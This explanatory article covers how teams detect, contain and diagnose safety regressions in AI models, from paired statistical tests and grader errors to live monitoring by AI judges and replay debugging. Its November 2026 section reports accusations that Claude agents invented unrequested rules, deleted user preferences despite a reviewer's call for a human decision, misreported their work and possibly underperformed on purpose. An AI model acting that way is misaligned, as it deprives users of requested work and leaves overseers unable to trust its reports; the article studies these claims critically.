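In the first row, every change is for the worse, which would be very unlikely by chance. In the last row, so many prompts changed in both directions that 12 extra failures would not be unusual by chance. Someone with only the two totals couldn't tell these cases apart.

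Kübler and colleagues consider it typical for a compressed model to get about half the answers right and for a tenth of its answers to differ from the original model's. In that case, ignoring the fact that both models answered the same questions makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Their test detected a drop of only 0.3 percentage points in a larger Llama model, using about 20,000 questions.

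A small *p*-value doesn't mean a large regression. In the example, an approximate 95% confidence interval for Δ runs from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, so the new version might be barely worse than the old one or might fail twice as often. A *p*-value above the threshold doesn't show that the new version is safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a regression. For a severe harm, it makes sense to delay a release on weaker evidence than the 5% threshold requires, because losing some time to a false alarm is better than missing a regression that could kill someone.

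### Several replies to each prompt

With one reply per prompt, some of the 18 new failures may be prompts that both versions fail occasionally. This randomness adds both new and fixed failures and makes a real difference harder to see. A team can reduce it by collecting *K* replies to each prompt from each version and comparing the failure rates. The variance of the estimated difference is then roughly

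(*V*ₚ + *V*ᵣ/*K*) / *N*,

where *V*ₚ is the variance between prompts in how much the failure rate changed, and *V*ᵣ is the variance from randomness in the replies. More replies shrink only the second term. Once it is small, further precision has to come from more prompts.

Wang shows how much this can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and an unpaired comparison, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing while averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that averaging was worthwhile because prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in these comparisons. The evidence comes from tests of abilities such as programming and mathematics, and a safety test on which most prompts never fail could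 behave differently.

Ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts shouldn't be counted as 10,000 independent cases, because replies to the same prompt are related. If one prompt's strange wording makes the new version fail all ten times, those failures show only one problem. The team should first calculate the difference in failure rate for each prompt, such as a rise from 1 failure in 10 replies to 4 in 10, and then test whether the average difference is above zero. One way is a permutation test, in which the team swaps the "old" and "new" labels at random for about half the prompts, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. If the versions were equally safe, the labels wouldn't matter, so the *p*-value is the share of shuffled averages at least as large as the real one.

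Repeated replies are expensive, but rerunning only the 18 new failures would be misleading. Those that failed by chance will tend to pass, and the regression will look smaller than it is. The prompts that failed before the update and passed after it also need to be rerun, on both versions.

Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to shorten a test: dropping questions whose scores never change. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and 5,604 questions got the same score every time. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the answers that changed when they compressed the model. This works well for measuring general accuracy but would be risky for safety, because the dropped questions contained the other 11% to 14% of changes, and a new failure would be most surprising on a prompt that the old version always handled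 safely.

### Harms too rare to show up

If a team collects *n* independent replies and finds no failures, the true failure rate *p* could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For example, finding no failures in 1,000 replies is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 in every 100,000 replies.

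A harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies would happen about 100 times a day in a product that sends 10 million replies daily, but a test of 1,000 replies would have only a 1% chance of catching it. A test of 100,000 replies would have a 63% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team would need to test about 300,000 replies and find no cases.

Detecting a change in such a rate is harder still. If an update doubled the rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a team would need roughly 2.4 million replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same prompts doesn't help much unless they tend to fail on the same ones. Even OpenAI's deployment simulations, with about 1.3 million conversations in all, were too small for this.

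Testing only the requests where the harm is likely takes far fewer samples. If a certain kind of crisis conversation makes up 1 in 1,000 requests and goes badly 1% of the time, it contributes one failure per 100,000 requests. A team could show that the rate within this group is below 1% with 300 clean replies from the group, instead of 300,000 sampled from all requests. But those 300 replies don't measure the same harm in other conversations, and the team has to know which group to sample.

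### Many comparisons

A safety test usually covers many kinds of harm, and every extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on two equally safe versions, the chance that at least one falsely shows a regression is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the *p* of 0.023 in the example would no longer count as significant.

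This protects against false alarms but makes real regressions easier to miss. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to get a single answer from several benchmarks:

- The pooled test adds up all the new and fixed failures as if they came from one large benchmark. It works best when an update makes everything slightly worse.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most striking decline and simulates how striking the worst decline would be by chance. It works best when only one benchmark is affected.
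- Fisher's method combines the *p*-values from the separate benchmarks and falls between the other two.

For one of their compressed models, the pooled test gave *p* = 0.21, so the model would have passed, but the max-drop test gave 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013. The max-drop test is often more useful for safety because an update can damage one behaviour, such as the response to delusions, without affecting the rest. A team that runs all three tests and raises an alarm if any *p*-value is below 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

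Another solution is to use the first test only to find categories that may have regressed. If one of 20 categories looks worse, the team writes new prompts for that category and tests it again. The second test is a single comparison, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies.

### Errors in the grader

The calculations so far assume that the team knows which replies are failures. In practice a grader, often another language model, makes that judgement, and it makes mistakes. Let *t* be the share of real failures that it catches and *f* the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, the measured rate is

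*m* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

and a team that knows *t* and *f* can recover the true rate as *p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). To estimate them, people read a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies without knowing which version wrote them.

Suppose a grader catches a share *t* of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones. If both rates are the same for the two versions, the measured difference is (*t* − *f*)Δ, where Δ is the true difference. With *t* at 90% and *f* at 1%, a true rise of 1.2 percentage points would appear as about 1.1. Consistent grader errors therefore make a regression look slightly smaller, but they don't create a false one.

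If a grader's errors depend on the version, safety can appear to regress when it hasn't. For example, the new version might repeat a dangerous request before declining it, and the grader might mistake the repetition for help. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of the old version's acceptable replies and 2.2% of the new version's, the measured failure rate would rise by about 1.2 points with no change in safety, which is the entire effect in the example. In the paired comparison, only 24 prompts have grades that changed between versions, so a person can read all 24 pairs of replies in an afternoon. This won't uncover failures that the grader missed in both versions, so the team also needs to read some of the replies that passed.

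Grader errors are a particular problem when measuring rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 replies, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies will produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. Missed failures also matter when a test of *n* replies finds no failures. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

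Teams also update their graders, sometimes at the same time as the product. Suppose last month's grader found the old version's 20 failures and this month's grader found the new version's 32. The team should run this month's grader on the old version's saved replies. If it finds 31 failures, the stricter grader accounts for 11 of the 12 extra failures. A team can't do this check if it saved only the scores and not the full text of the old replies.

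### Testing by slice

A single changed reply may be due to chance, and an average over the whole test can hide a serious problem in one part of it. Testers can divide a test into slices, groups of related cases, and compare the versions within each one. Suppose the team with 1,000 prompts had divided them into 12 slices beforehand, and nine of the 18 new failures fell in a slice of long conversations about self-harm that had no fixed failures. The paired test on that slice gives *p* ≈ 0.004, just below the Bonferroni threshold for 12 comparisons. The other slices together have nine new failures and six fixed ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* ≈ 0.6), so the team can focus on the self-harm conversations when looking for the cause.

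People can define slices by topic, language or length of conversation. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, present a method that finds them automatically and then predicts which have regressed, so that a team needn't rerun the whole test after every change. They tried it on a programming agent that repairs faults in software, so their results concern quality, not safety. The method has four steps:

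1. Run the old version on every case and save its logs. From each log, calculate ten measures of how the agent worked, such as how much of its effort went into testing and how often it edited the same file.
2. Search for a good division into slices. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random divisions, then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. A good slice contains cases with similar measures that the old version either nearly always solved or nearly always failed.
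3. After an update, run the new version on only one to four cases from each slice.
4. Use the changes in results and working habits to predict whether each slice got worse, got better or stayed the same, and put the slices most likely to have regressed at the top of a list.

The researchers tested four updates, two to the model and two to the prompt, on 500 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Three of the updates improved the average but made some slices worse. Replacing Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, raised the share of tasks solved from 71.4% to 76.8%, but 7 of 52 slices declined. One prompt revision raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 slices declined.

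On average, at least 97% of the cases in a CASPER slice had the same result under the old version, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. CASPER's ranking also placed the regressed slices nearer the top than a random order did. On a summary score of ranking quality, it beat the random order by 8% to 49%, depending on the update and the number of cases per slice.

These gains are probably optimistic, because Muse and colleagues report the best-performing variant of the method for each update. They also count any rise in a slice's failure rate as a regression, and with slices of 5 to 19 cases, a single new failure can be enough. The selection of slices makes false regressions more likely. If the old version solved every case in a slice, perhaps with some luck, the slice can't improve and any random change will look like a regression. Running the old version a second time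 would show how many slices "regress" by chance.

Testers can also group cases by the kind of variation they introduce. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that makes small changes to a text, such as adding spaces or a typing error, and checks whether the model's answer changes when it should and stays the same when it should. The tool tests classifiers, which assign labels such as "positive" or "negative" to a text, not chatbots. To separate new fragility from ordinary mistakes, it compares the old and new versions of a model only on texts that both label correctly in their original form.

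In a pilot with four versions of a classifier, Alteron flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough under its rules to block a release. In the clearest case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers that stayed the same when the text had extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. That comparison covered 7,513 texts, so chance can't explain the drop. Alteron flags declines that pass a fixed threshold without testing for significance, so a flag based on few texts would be less reliable.

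### Predicting which cases will regress

Sheng and Lu looked for a signal in the model's own calculations that could predict new failures, so that a team could send risky requests to the old version or to a person. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open models, plus the jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case because the newer model was so much stronger. They measured correctness rather than safety, using two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

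Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but also produced new failures. Some signals of regression risk used one model, such as its confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer). Others compared the two versions, for example by how much more probable the new model's answer was under the new model than under the old one. Each signal's score was how often it ranked a new failure as riskier than a case that had not regressed. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1.

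No signal was best for every kind of task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Comparisons between versions helped most often with programming, where a fluent, confident answer can still contain a bug, and with harder mathematics in three of the five main updates. Combining several comparison signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone. New failures, especially in programming, were not just on questions that had been hard for the old model.

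Part of the apparent success also depended on knowing the right answers. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 when the researchers counted only questions the old model had answered correctly. A company handling live requests can't select questions this way, and without the selection the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one programming test, this caught 29% of the new failures and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In two other tests, it caught 31% and 40% but did not clearly improve overall accuracy, because the old model failed some questions that the new one had learned to answer. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment would probably do worse. The programming benchmarks were also small, with only 10 to 17 new failures per update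 on HumanEval.

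## Noticing a regression after release and responding first

Harms too rare to show up in tests before release can still happen many times a day once a product is in wide use. The company won't see most of these cases directly, so it has to infer the problem from complaints, ratings and automated alarms, which often come late or reflect only some of its users.

### Signals that arrive after release

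The delays in this table are rough and vary between products. Safety monitors are programs that grade live conversations for known harms.

| Signal | Usual delay | What it over-represents | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitors | Minutes to hours | Harms that already have a grader | New kinds of harm |
| Thumbs-down ratings | Hours to days | Replies that annoy people | Flattery, and errors the user can't see |
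| Staff use | Hours to days | Programming and office work | Children, people in crisis, less common languages |
| Support tickets | Days | Paying customers, lost work | People who simply stop using the product |
| Public complaints | Days to weeks | Developers and other heavy users | Private or embarrassing harms |
| Press reports | Weeks | Striking cases with screenshots | Common but undramatic failures |

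Ratings come quickly but are slow to reveal harm to a small group. Suppose users give 10,000 ratings a day and 10% are thumbs-down. Chance typically moves the daily figure by about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 11% would stand out within a day. But if 20 of those daily ratings come from conversations about personal crises, and an update doubles the thumbs-down share in that group to 20%, the overall figure rises by only 0.02 points, or two thumbs-down a day, which is too small to notice. A team that tracked crisis conversations separately would need about four days to be fairly confident of the change.

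Public complaints can reveal a fault that the company's own checks missed, but they are poor evidence of its cause. From late August 2025, programmers complained on Reddit, X and YouTube that Claude had become worse at writing code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, some suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening the model or serving a compressed version. Others blamed the users, whose conversations and programs had grown longer and harder to handle. Anthropic confirmed two bugs in smaller Claude models while it was still investigating the largest model, and said user feedback had helped it find and prioritise the problems. Users had made similar complaints about GPT-4 in 2023, but OpenAI denied making major changes to its released models, and many people attributed the frustration to rising expectations.

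A second wave of complaints, about Claude Code in spring 2026, also concerned quality rather than safety. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that people could no longer trust Claude with complex engineering, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The testing platform BridgeBench reported that accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, which seemed to confirm the decline. But according to TechDefused, the researcher Paul Calcraft found that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that performance on comparable tasks had changed only modestly.

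Fortune reported the backlash on April 14 in Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026). Ten days later, Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) reported the company's explanation. The users were right that something had gone wrong, though the BridgeBench figure was weak evidence for it.

### Models that review conversations

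According to Sheahan, OpenAI looks for failures that no monitor covers by giving past ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, which it calls an AI judge. The judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, such as when someone asking for advice becomes steadily more discouraged. It then assesses whether a mistake by ChatGPT might explain the change, and writes a diagnosis with quotations as evidence. Models then group similar diagnoses to show which faults recur.

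In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or providing a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and reported, annoyed, that all the data was gone. A grader given only the request and the code could easily have missed the mistake.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Reviewers can use mood to decide which conversations to read first, but reading only those in which it worsened would miss most violations. For example, if mood worsens in 10% of conversations and violations are twice as common there as in the rest, those conversations contain only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, of all violations.

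Worsening mood is an especially poor cue for sycophancy. A man whose chatbot congratulates him on giving up his medicine may leave the conversation happier. The cue can also miss harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT rewrote a user's message pressing someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge made what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", examining the conversation only because the user's messages sounded distressed.

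People also get upset when a chatbot correctly refuses to help them, so an update that improves safety could increase the number of unhappy conversations. And when an agent works for hours without a message from its user, there is little evidence of the user's mood.

To look for a regression, a company can compare the judges' diagnoses for two versions. OpenAI's judges found that GPT-5's faults involved tone more often than GPT-4o's did, but that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. They rated GPT-5.1 as more honest than GPT-5 and better at following instructions. These findings matched public reactions and OpenAI's other evaluations, which is encouraging, but finding a regression that nobody knows about is a harder test. The comparison used each version's own conversations, so some of the differences could come from who used it and what they asked.

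Sheahan tested three OpenAI models as judges on a mixture of real conversations and red-teaming examples. They had to find the problems and score each from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe), and Sheahan compared the scores with those of human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at both tasks. Giving a judge more time to reason also improved its severity scores, though by less. The measure for finding problems was

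F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where precision *P* is the share of flagged cases that are real problems and recall *R* is the share of real problems that the judge flags. The better judges gained mainly in recall.

Problems were more common in this test than in real use, so a judge with a good F1 score could still raise mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose a judge catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable conversations. If half the test cases contain problems, 94% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% of real conversations contain problems, just 14% of its flags are correct. Staff therefore need to read a sample of the conversations behind a group of diagnoses before treating the group as a finding.

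### Preserving and reproducing the failure

Whichever signal arrives first, the team should start by saving the evidence. A screenshot of a bad reply leaves out most of what produced it, so the team needs the full conversation, the time, the exact versions of the model and system prompt, the settings, the contents of memory, any tool results, and any draft that a filter blocked. The team should also pause automatic deletion of the relevant logs and keep a working copy of the suspect version.

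Next, the team sends the same request many times. If the product fails 5% of the time, five runs will all look fine 77% of the time, and the team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The team also sends the request to the old version the same number of times to see whether the failure is new. If an agent deleted files or sent messages in the original incident, the team should test in a copy of its environment to avoid repeating the damage.

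Sometimes the team can't reproduce a reported failure. The report may still be accurate, because the product's saved memory about the user may have changed since the failure, or the original request may have gone to a faulty server. The team should record the attempt and keep the report open, especially if the harm was serious.

### Rating severity

The team needs to rate an incident's severity before it knows the cause, because the rating determines how quickly it has to act. The judges score the fault in one conversation from 0 to 7. To rate a whole incident, the team also has to consider how many people it affects, whether the damage is reversible, and whether the problem is growing.

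Suppose an update raises the rate at which a chatbot encourages people to stop essential medicine from 1 to 4 in 100,000 replies. The product sends 10 million replies a day, and the company has released the update to 10% of traffic. The number of extra bad replies is

replies per day × share on the new version × Δ = 10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.00003 = 30 a day.

The harm could be fatal, and nobody can undo it. The number will also rise to 300 a day if the rollout continues. A rude reply with the same reach would be much less urgent, because the company could apologise and the user would probably suffer no lasting harm.

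It is safer to put any credible risk of death in the highest class, however few people it affects, than to multiply separate scores for harm, reach, reversibility and trend. With multiplication, a low score for reach could offset a lethal harm. Early estimates of reach are also unreliable, since most people who receive a bad reply never report it.

### Matching the onset to a log of changes

A change log records every change to the product, including when it began, what share of traffic it reached, and who made it. It needs to cover changes to weights, system prompts, default settings, memory, tools, filters, the rules that select a model, serving software, and graders. Routine changes belong in it too, because engineers can be wrong about which changes are harmless.

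The team should date the onset by when the bad replies or actions occurred, not by when complaints arrived. Jake Kozloski, head of the dating company Keeper, complained publicly on November 27, 2026, that Claude had tampered with the company's software. The disputed deletion is dated October 22 in the logs he released, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026). Someone who checked only changes made in the week before his complaint would have looked in the wrong month.

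The way failures increase can also narrow the search. If a change reaches a share *s*(*t*) of traffic at time *t*, the expected failure rate is

*p*(*t*) = *p*(old) + *s*(*t*)Δ.

In the medicine example, a staged rollout to 5%, 25% and then 100% of traffic would raise the rate from 1 per 100,000 replies to 1.15, 1.75 and then 4. A new system prompt that reached everyone overnight would raise it straight to 4. Because these harms are so rare, the team may need several days of data to tell the two patterns apart.

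A change that coincides with the start of a regression may not be its cause. During the complaints about Claude Code, users asked about a label in the software, "redact-thinking-2026-02-12". According to TechDefused, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that it marked an interface change that hid the model's reasoning from view and reduced delay. He also acknowledged that the default reasoning effort was now medium. Anthropic later named that less conspicuous setting as one of the three causes.

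One named person should own the incident and have authority over changes in every layer. Otherwise the model team may wait for the product team to rule out a faulty prompt, while the product team waits to hear whether the weights are at fault.

### Containment before the cause is known

The owner often has to limit the harm before anyone can explain it. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI first changed the system prompt and then rolled back the model. The main options differ in speed, in their side effects, and in how much evidence they leave for the investigation:

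| Option | Typical speed | Side effects | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | Hours to a day; about 24 hours for GPT-4o | Removes improvements and brings back old faults | The faulty version, if nobody keeps a working copy |
| Prompt patch | Minutes to hours | May alter unrelated replies or only hide the fault | A clean comparison between replies before and after the patch |
| Feature switch-off | Minutes, if the feature has a switch | Users lose the feature | Its stored data, if switching it off clears them |
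| Tighter filter | Minutes to hours | Blocks more harmless replies | Blocked drafts, if the logs don't keep them |
| Lower traffic share | Minutes to hours | Leaves some users exposed | Little, since both versions keep running |

If the harm is mild and the evidence uncertain, lowering the traffic share is a good option because staff can keep comparing the two versions on live requests. If people could die, it is hard to justify leaving even 1% of users on the suspect version. In the medicine example, leaving a fully rolled-out update in place for two more days of investigation would mean about 600 extra bad replies. If a rollback proved unnecessary, users would mostly lose the update's improvements for a few days, unless the rollback also removed an important safety fix.

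A team can combine these measures, for example by patching the prompt immediately while starting a slower rollback. If the failures then stop, it won't know which measure stopped them. So it should record each measure in the change log, with its time and the share of traffic it reached, and save copies of the product from before and after. It also has to check whether the measures cause new harms. A hastily written instruction to avoid medical advice, for instance, could stop the chatbot from telling someone to call an ambulance.

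### Privacy limits

To understand a failure, somebody usually has to read the conversation where it happened. The conversations that matter most for safety may be about illness, abuse or suicide, which people have good reason to keep private. OpenAI's judges review only conversations from users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on degraded Claude answers that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining faulty conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

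If a regression causes 30 bad replies a day and staff are allowed to read only 5% of conversations, they will find at most one or two of those replies a day. Collecting 20 examples would take about two weeks, compared with less than a day if they could read everything. The examples may also be unrepresentative, because people who share their data may use the product differently from those who don't.

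When someone reports a failure, the company can ask for permission to read that one conversation. It can also use a model to analyze the conversations and show staff only the grouped diagnoses, but staff then can't check whether the diagnoses are correct. Or it can write a similar request without the personal details, which protects the user but may remove the detail that triggered the failure.

Outsiders have even less evidence. For the examples in her post, Sheahan translated some conversations into English, removed direct quotations and paraphrased the judges' findings. This was a reasonable way to protect the users, but it means readers can't judge the diagnoses for themselves.

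### The dispute over Claude in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". His post received nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Three days later, an artist who posts as Astropulse compared two image generators. The one he had built with Claude still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean pictures after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions and slowed the training, even though the software passed its tests.

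None of these reports compares Claude with an earlier version on the same task, so they don't establish a regression. They still raise a safety concern, because people can't properly control an agent that overrides their instructions and misreports its work.

Kozloski provided the most detailed evidence. Keeper's engineers had told Claude to use every preference members stated about looks, including skin tone, unless it made the matching less accurate. According to Freedom Bunker's account of his timeline, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" on October 20 and shelved it, and another added skin tone half an hour later. On October 22, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. A reviewing agent then recommended that a human decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. Kozloski said about 6.5% of the members who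 had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences completely. Nearly a quarter of these members also lost preferences about other features, such as blue eyes.

He also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimated members' IQ, but he had not released the logs for this claim, according to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*.

Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to examine the logs, disputed his claim that Claude had acted silently. Claude had told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and a line in the summary sent for code review also mentioned it. Kozloski replied that no human read every line of the code, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

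Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work. Its spokesperson, Edwin Arbus, offered another explanation, "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that Arbus also said Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research when it serves the model. He acknowledged that the company had limited some research skills when training one model, Fable 5.2, including writing kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Astropulse could therefore have received worse help with some tasks without the model trying to deceive him, though it isn't clear that he used Fable 5.2 or needed those skills.

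Many developers distrusted the denial because Anthropic had hidden a restriction before. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly made the model less effective at some work on building advanced AI models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objected that a researcher could never know whether the restriction had affected a particular request. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy after two days. It now sends such requests to another model and tells the user.

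Much of the evidence against Claude came from asking another AI model to look for wrongdoing. Kozloski asked Neon to check Keeper's code for "subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". Another developer told it to find "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Such requests can lead a model to describe ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Claude's confessions are no better as evidence. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the technologist Drew Breunig pointed out that a model will nearly always apologise after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

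A fairer audit would remove the authors' names and mix Claude's code with code from other models and from people. The auditor would get a neutral question, such as which parts of the code depart from the instructions. If the auditor found unrequested rules just as often in the other code, the accusation against Claude in particular would be much weaker.

Investigators could also give Claude and other models the same starting files, instructions and computing time, and repeat each task many times. Arbus said Astropulse's comparison didn't meet this standard because the Neon session had started from Claude's work, and he asked for session IDs so that Anthropic could investigate. The tasks should include both AI research and unrelated work of similar difficulty. If overcaution is the cause, the problem should appear in long tasks on many subjects, the logs should show a rule the model made for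 itself, and removing that rule should improve the results. A restriction aimed at competitors should mainly affect AI research.

The testers could check whether Claude lacks a skill or is deliberately underperforming by giving it the same programming problem twice, once as part of building a rival model and once as a harmless exercise. A model without the skill should do badly both times. If Claude did well only on the exercise, either it was holding back or the stated purpose had triggered a hidden restriction. Anthropic's serving records could show which, but sceptics would probably want an outside auditor to examine the records.

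Overcaution is the more plausible source of Keeper's rule, based on the evidence Kozloski released. A dating service doesn't compete with Anthropic, and the logs show agents treating skin tone as a protected trait and later copying the rule into another task. But overcaution doesn't fully explain Claude's inaccurate reports. On November 19, it drafted a message telling Keeper's machine-learning lead that every preference was in use. Eleven minutes later, it noted that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences about looks. Claude may have discovered the problem only after writing the message, but it had already told an engineer about the deletion in October. The full logs might show whether the agent that wrote the November message had access to that information.

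## Separating model causes from product causes by changing one part at a time

A team that has contained a regression and saved the evidence can look for the cause by replay, which means running recorded requests again with one part of the system changed. Suppose a company released new weights and a new system prompt on the same day, and its chatbot now more often leaves out the warning about withdrawal symptoms when people ask about stopping a medicine. The team sends a few thousand recorded questions of this kind to the new product with the old weights restored. If the warnings return, the new weights contributed to their loss. Every run uses the same requests and the same grader, so the difference can't come from changes in what people ask or how answers are graded.

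### Swapping one part

The team can also swap the system prompt, the harness, a setting, the output filter or the serving build (the exact version of the serving software), one at a time. The filter is a sensible place to start because the team can pass saved drafts through the old and new versions without generating any text. Swapping the weights, prompt, settings or serving build requires new replies, which the team compares using the same paired tests it uses before a release. The harness usually comes last because testing it means running the agent's tools.

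When the team replays recorded material, it can keep most of the product layer the same by sending the assembled input, which is the complete text the model originally received. Any difference between two runs with the same settings then has to come from the weights or the serving layer. If the team sends only the user's original message, the product adds its current system prompt, memory and search results, any of which may have changed.

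The first replay should leave every part of the updated product unchanged. As in OpenAI's check on its ChatGPT forecasts, the team resends requests that the updated product has already handled. If the failure rate in the replay doesn't match the rate in real use, the test setup will distort every later comparison.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the same approach with coding agents. Researchers started from 120,000 recorded runs in which GPT-5.4 had worked for OpenAI employees. When GPT-5.4 repeated the work with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched the recorded ones. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories. Because the first comparison found little error in the simulation, the increase more plausibly came from the new model than from the simulated tools.

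OpenAI regenerates only one reply per conversation, so the earlier replies still come from the old model. A fault that builds up over many turns, such as growing flattery, could look smaller in replay than in real use. OpenAI reports that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates.

### What the logs must hold

*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging systems of several cooperating agents, gives four conditions for a faithful replay:

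1. The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same as in the original run.
2. The software around the model always does the same thing when it has the same state and input.
3. The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. Before the replay software returns a recorded result, it checks that the request matches the original and comes at the same point in the run.

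For an ordinary chatbot, a team that saved the evidence when the failure was discovered already has much of this. It also needs the assembled input and a record of which serving build and filter handled the request. The log should include the prompt's full text, because a label such as "support prompt, version 3" is of little use if somebody can edit the prompt without changing the label.

Even with a complete log, a hosted model may not give the same replies again, because they can vary at temperature zero. Some current models may not let developers set the temperature at all, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026). The paper therefore reports how often replayed actions match the originals instead of claiming an exact replay. A model running locally on one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, did replay exactly. A team needs only reproducible failure rates to measure a regression,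 but it may need the exact sequence to explain one strange run.

### Why agents are harder to replay

Once an agent's surroundings have changed, a team can't reproduce an incident just by sending the agent the old instructions again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to test one part of an agent against a recorded incident. Developers mark every point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and the software saves the inputs and outputs at each point. In a "cut-point replay", selected steps run live with new code while the others return their recorded results.

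In one incident, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. A replay reused the model's mistaken order but ran the trading tool live. The original tool made the sale again, and a corrected one blocked it. The part under suspicion always has to run live, because a replay that also took the tool's result from the record would have returned the bad sale whatever the tool's code did.

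The method gave the right answer in all six incidents Chawla and Koul tried, but they wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used a simulated model. Their results show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would find the cause of a real failure. The records also omit anything a step reads without declaring it, such as the current time or the contents of a database.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how much such hidden state can matter. Liu and Lu took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications, and reran the recorded code without calling a model. Using the recorded settings, they reproduced the printed output, database changes and test results of 42 runs. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, they reproduced 68.

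Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the runs that failed the stricter check, the first difference was in the text of a login token's expiry time, and at least 24 of these still ended with the same database changes and test results. But a replay can match on every check and still be wrong. In one case, two reconstructions had identical output and database contents, but one used a single login token throughout and the other used 20. After both logged out, the original token no longer worked in the first reconstruction but could still change a playlist in the second. A team studying whether an agent exceeds its permissions could easily draw the wrong conclusion from such a replay.

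Another problem with swapping the weights is that a different model takes different actions, so the recorded tool results soon stop applying. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how soon this happens by interrupting programming agents 30% or 70% of the way through a task, rebuilding their working environment, and letting either the same model or a different one continue. The models were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

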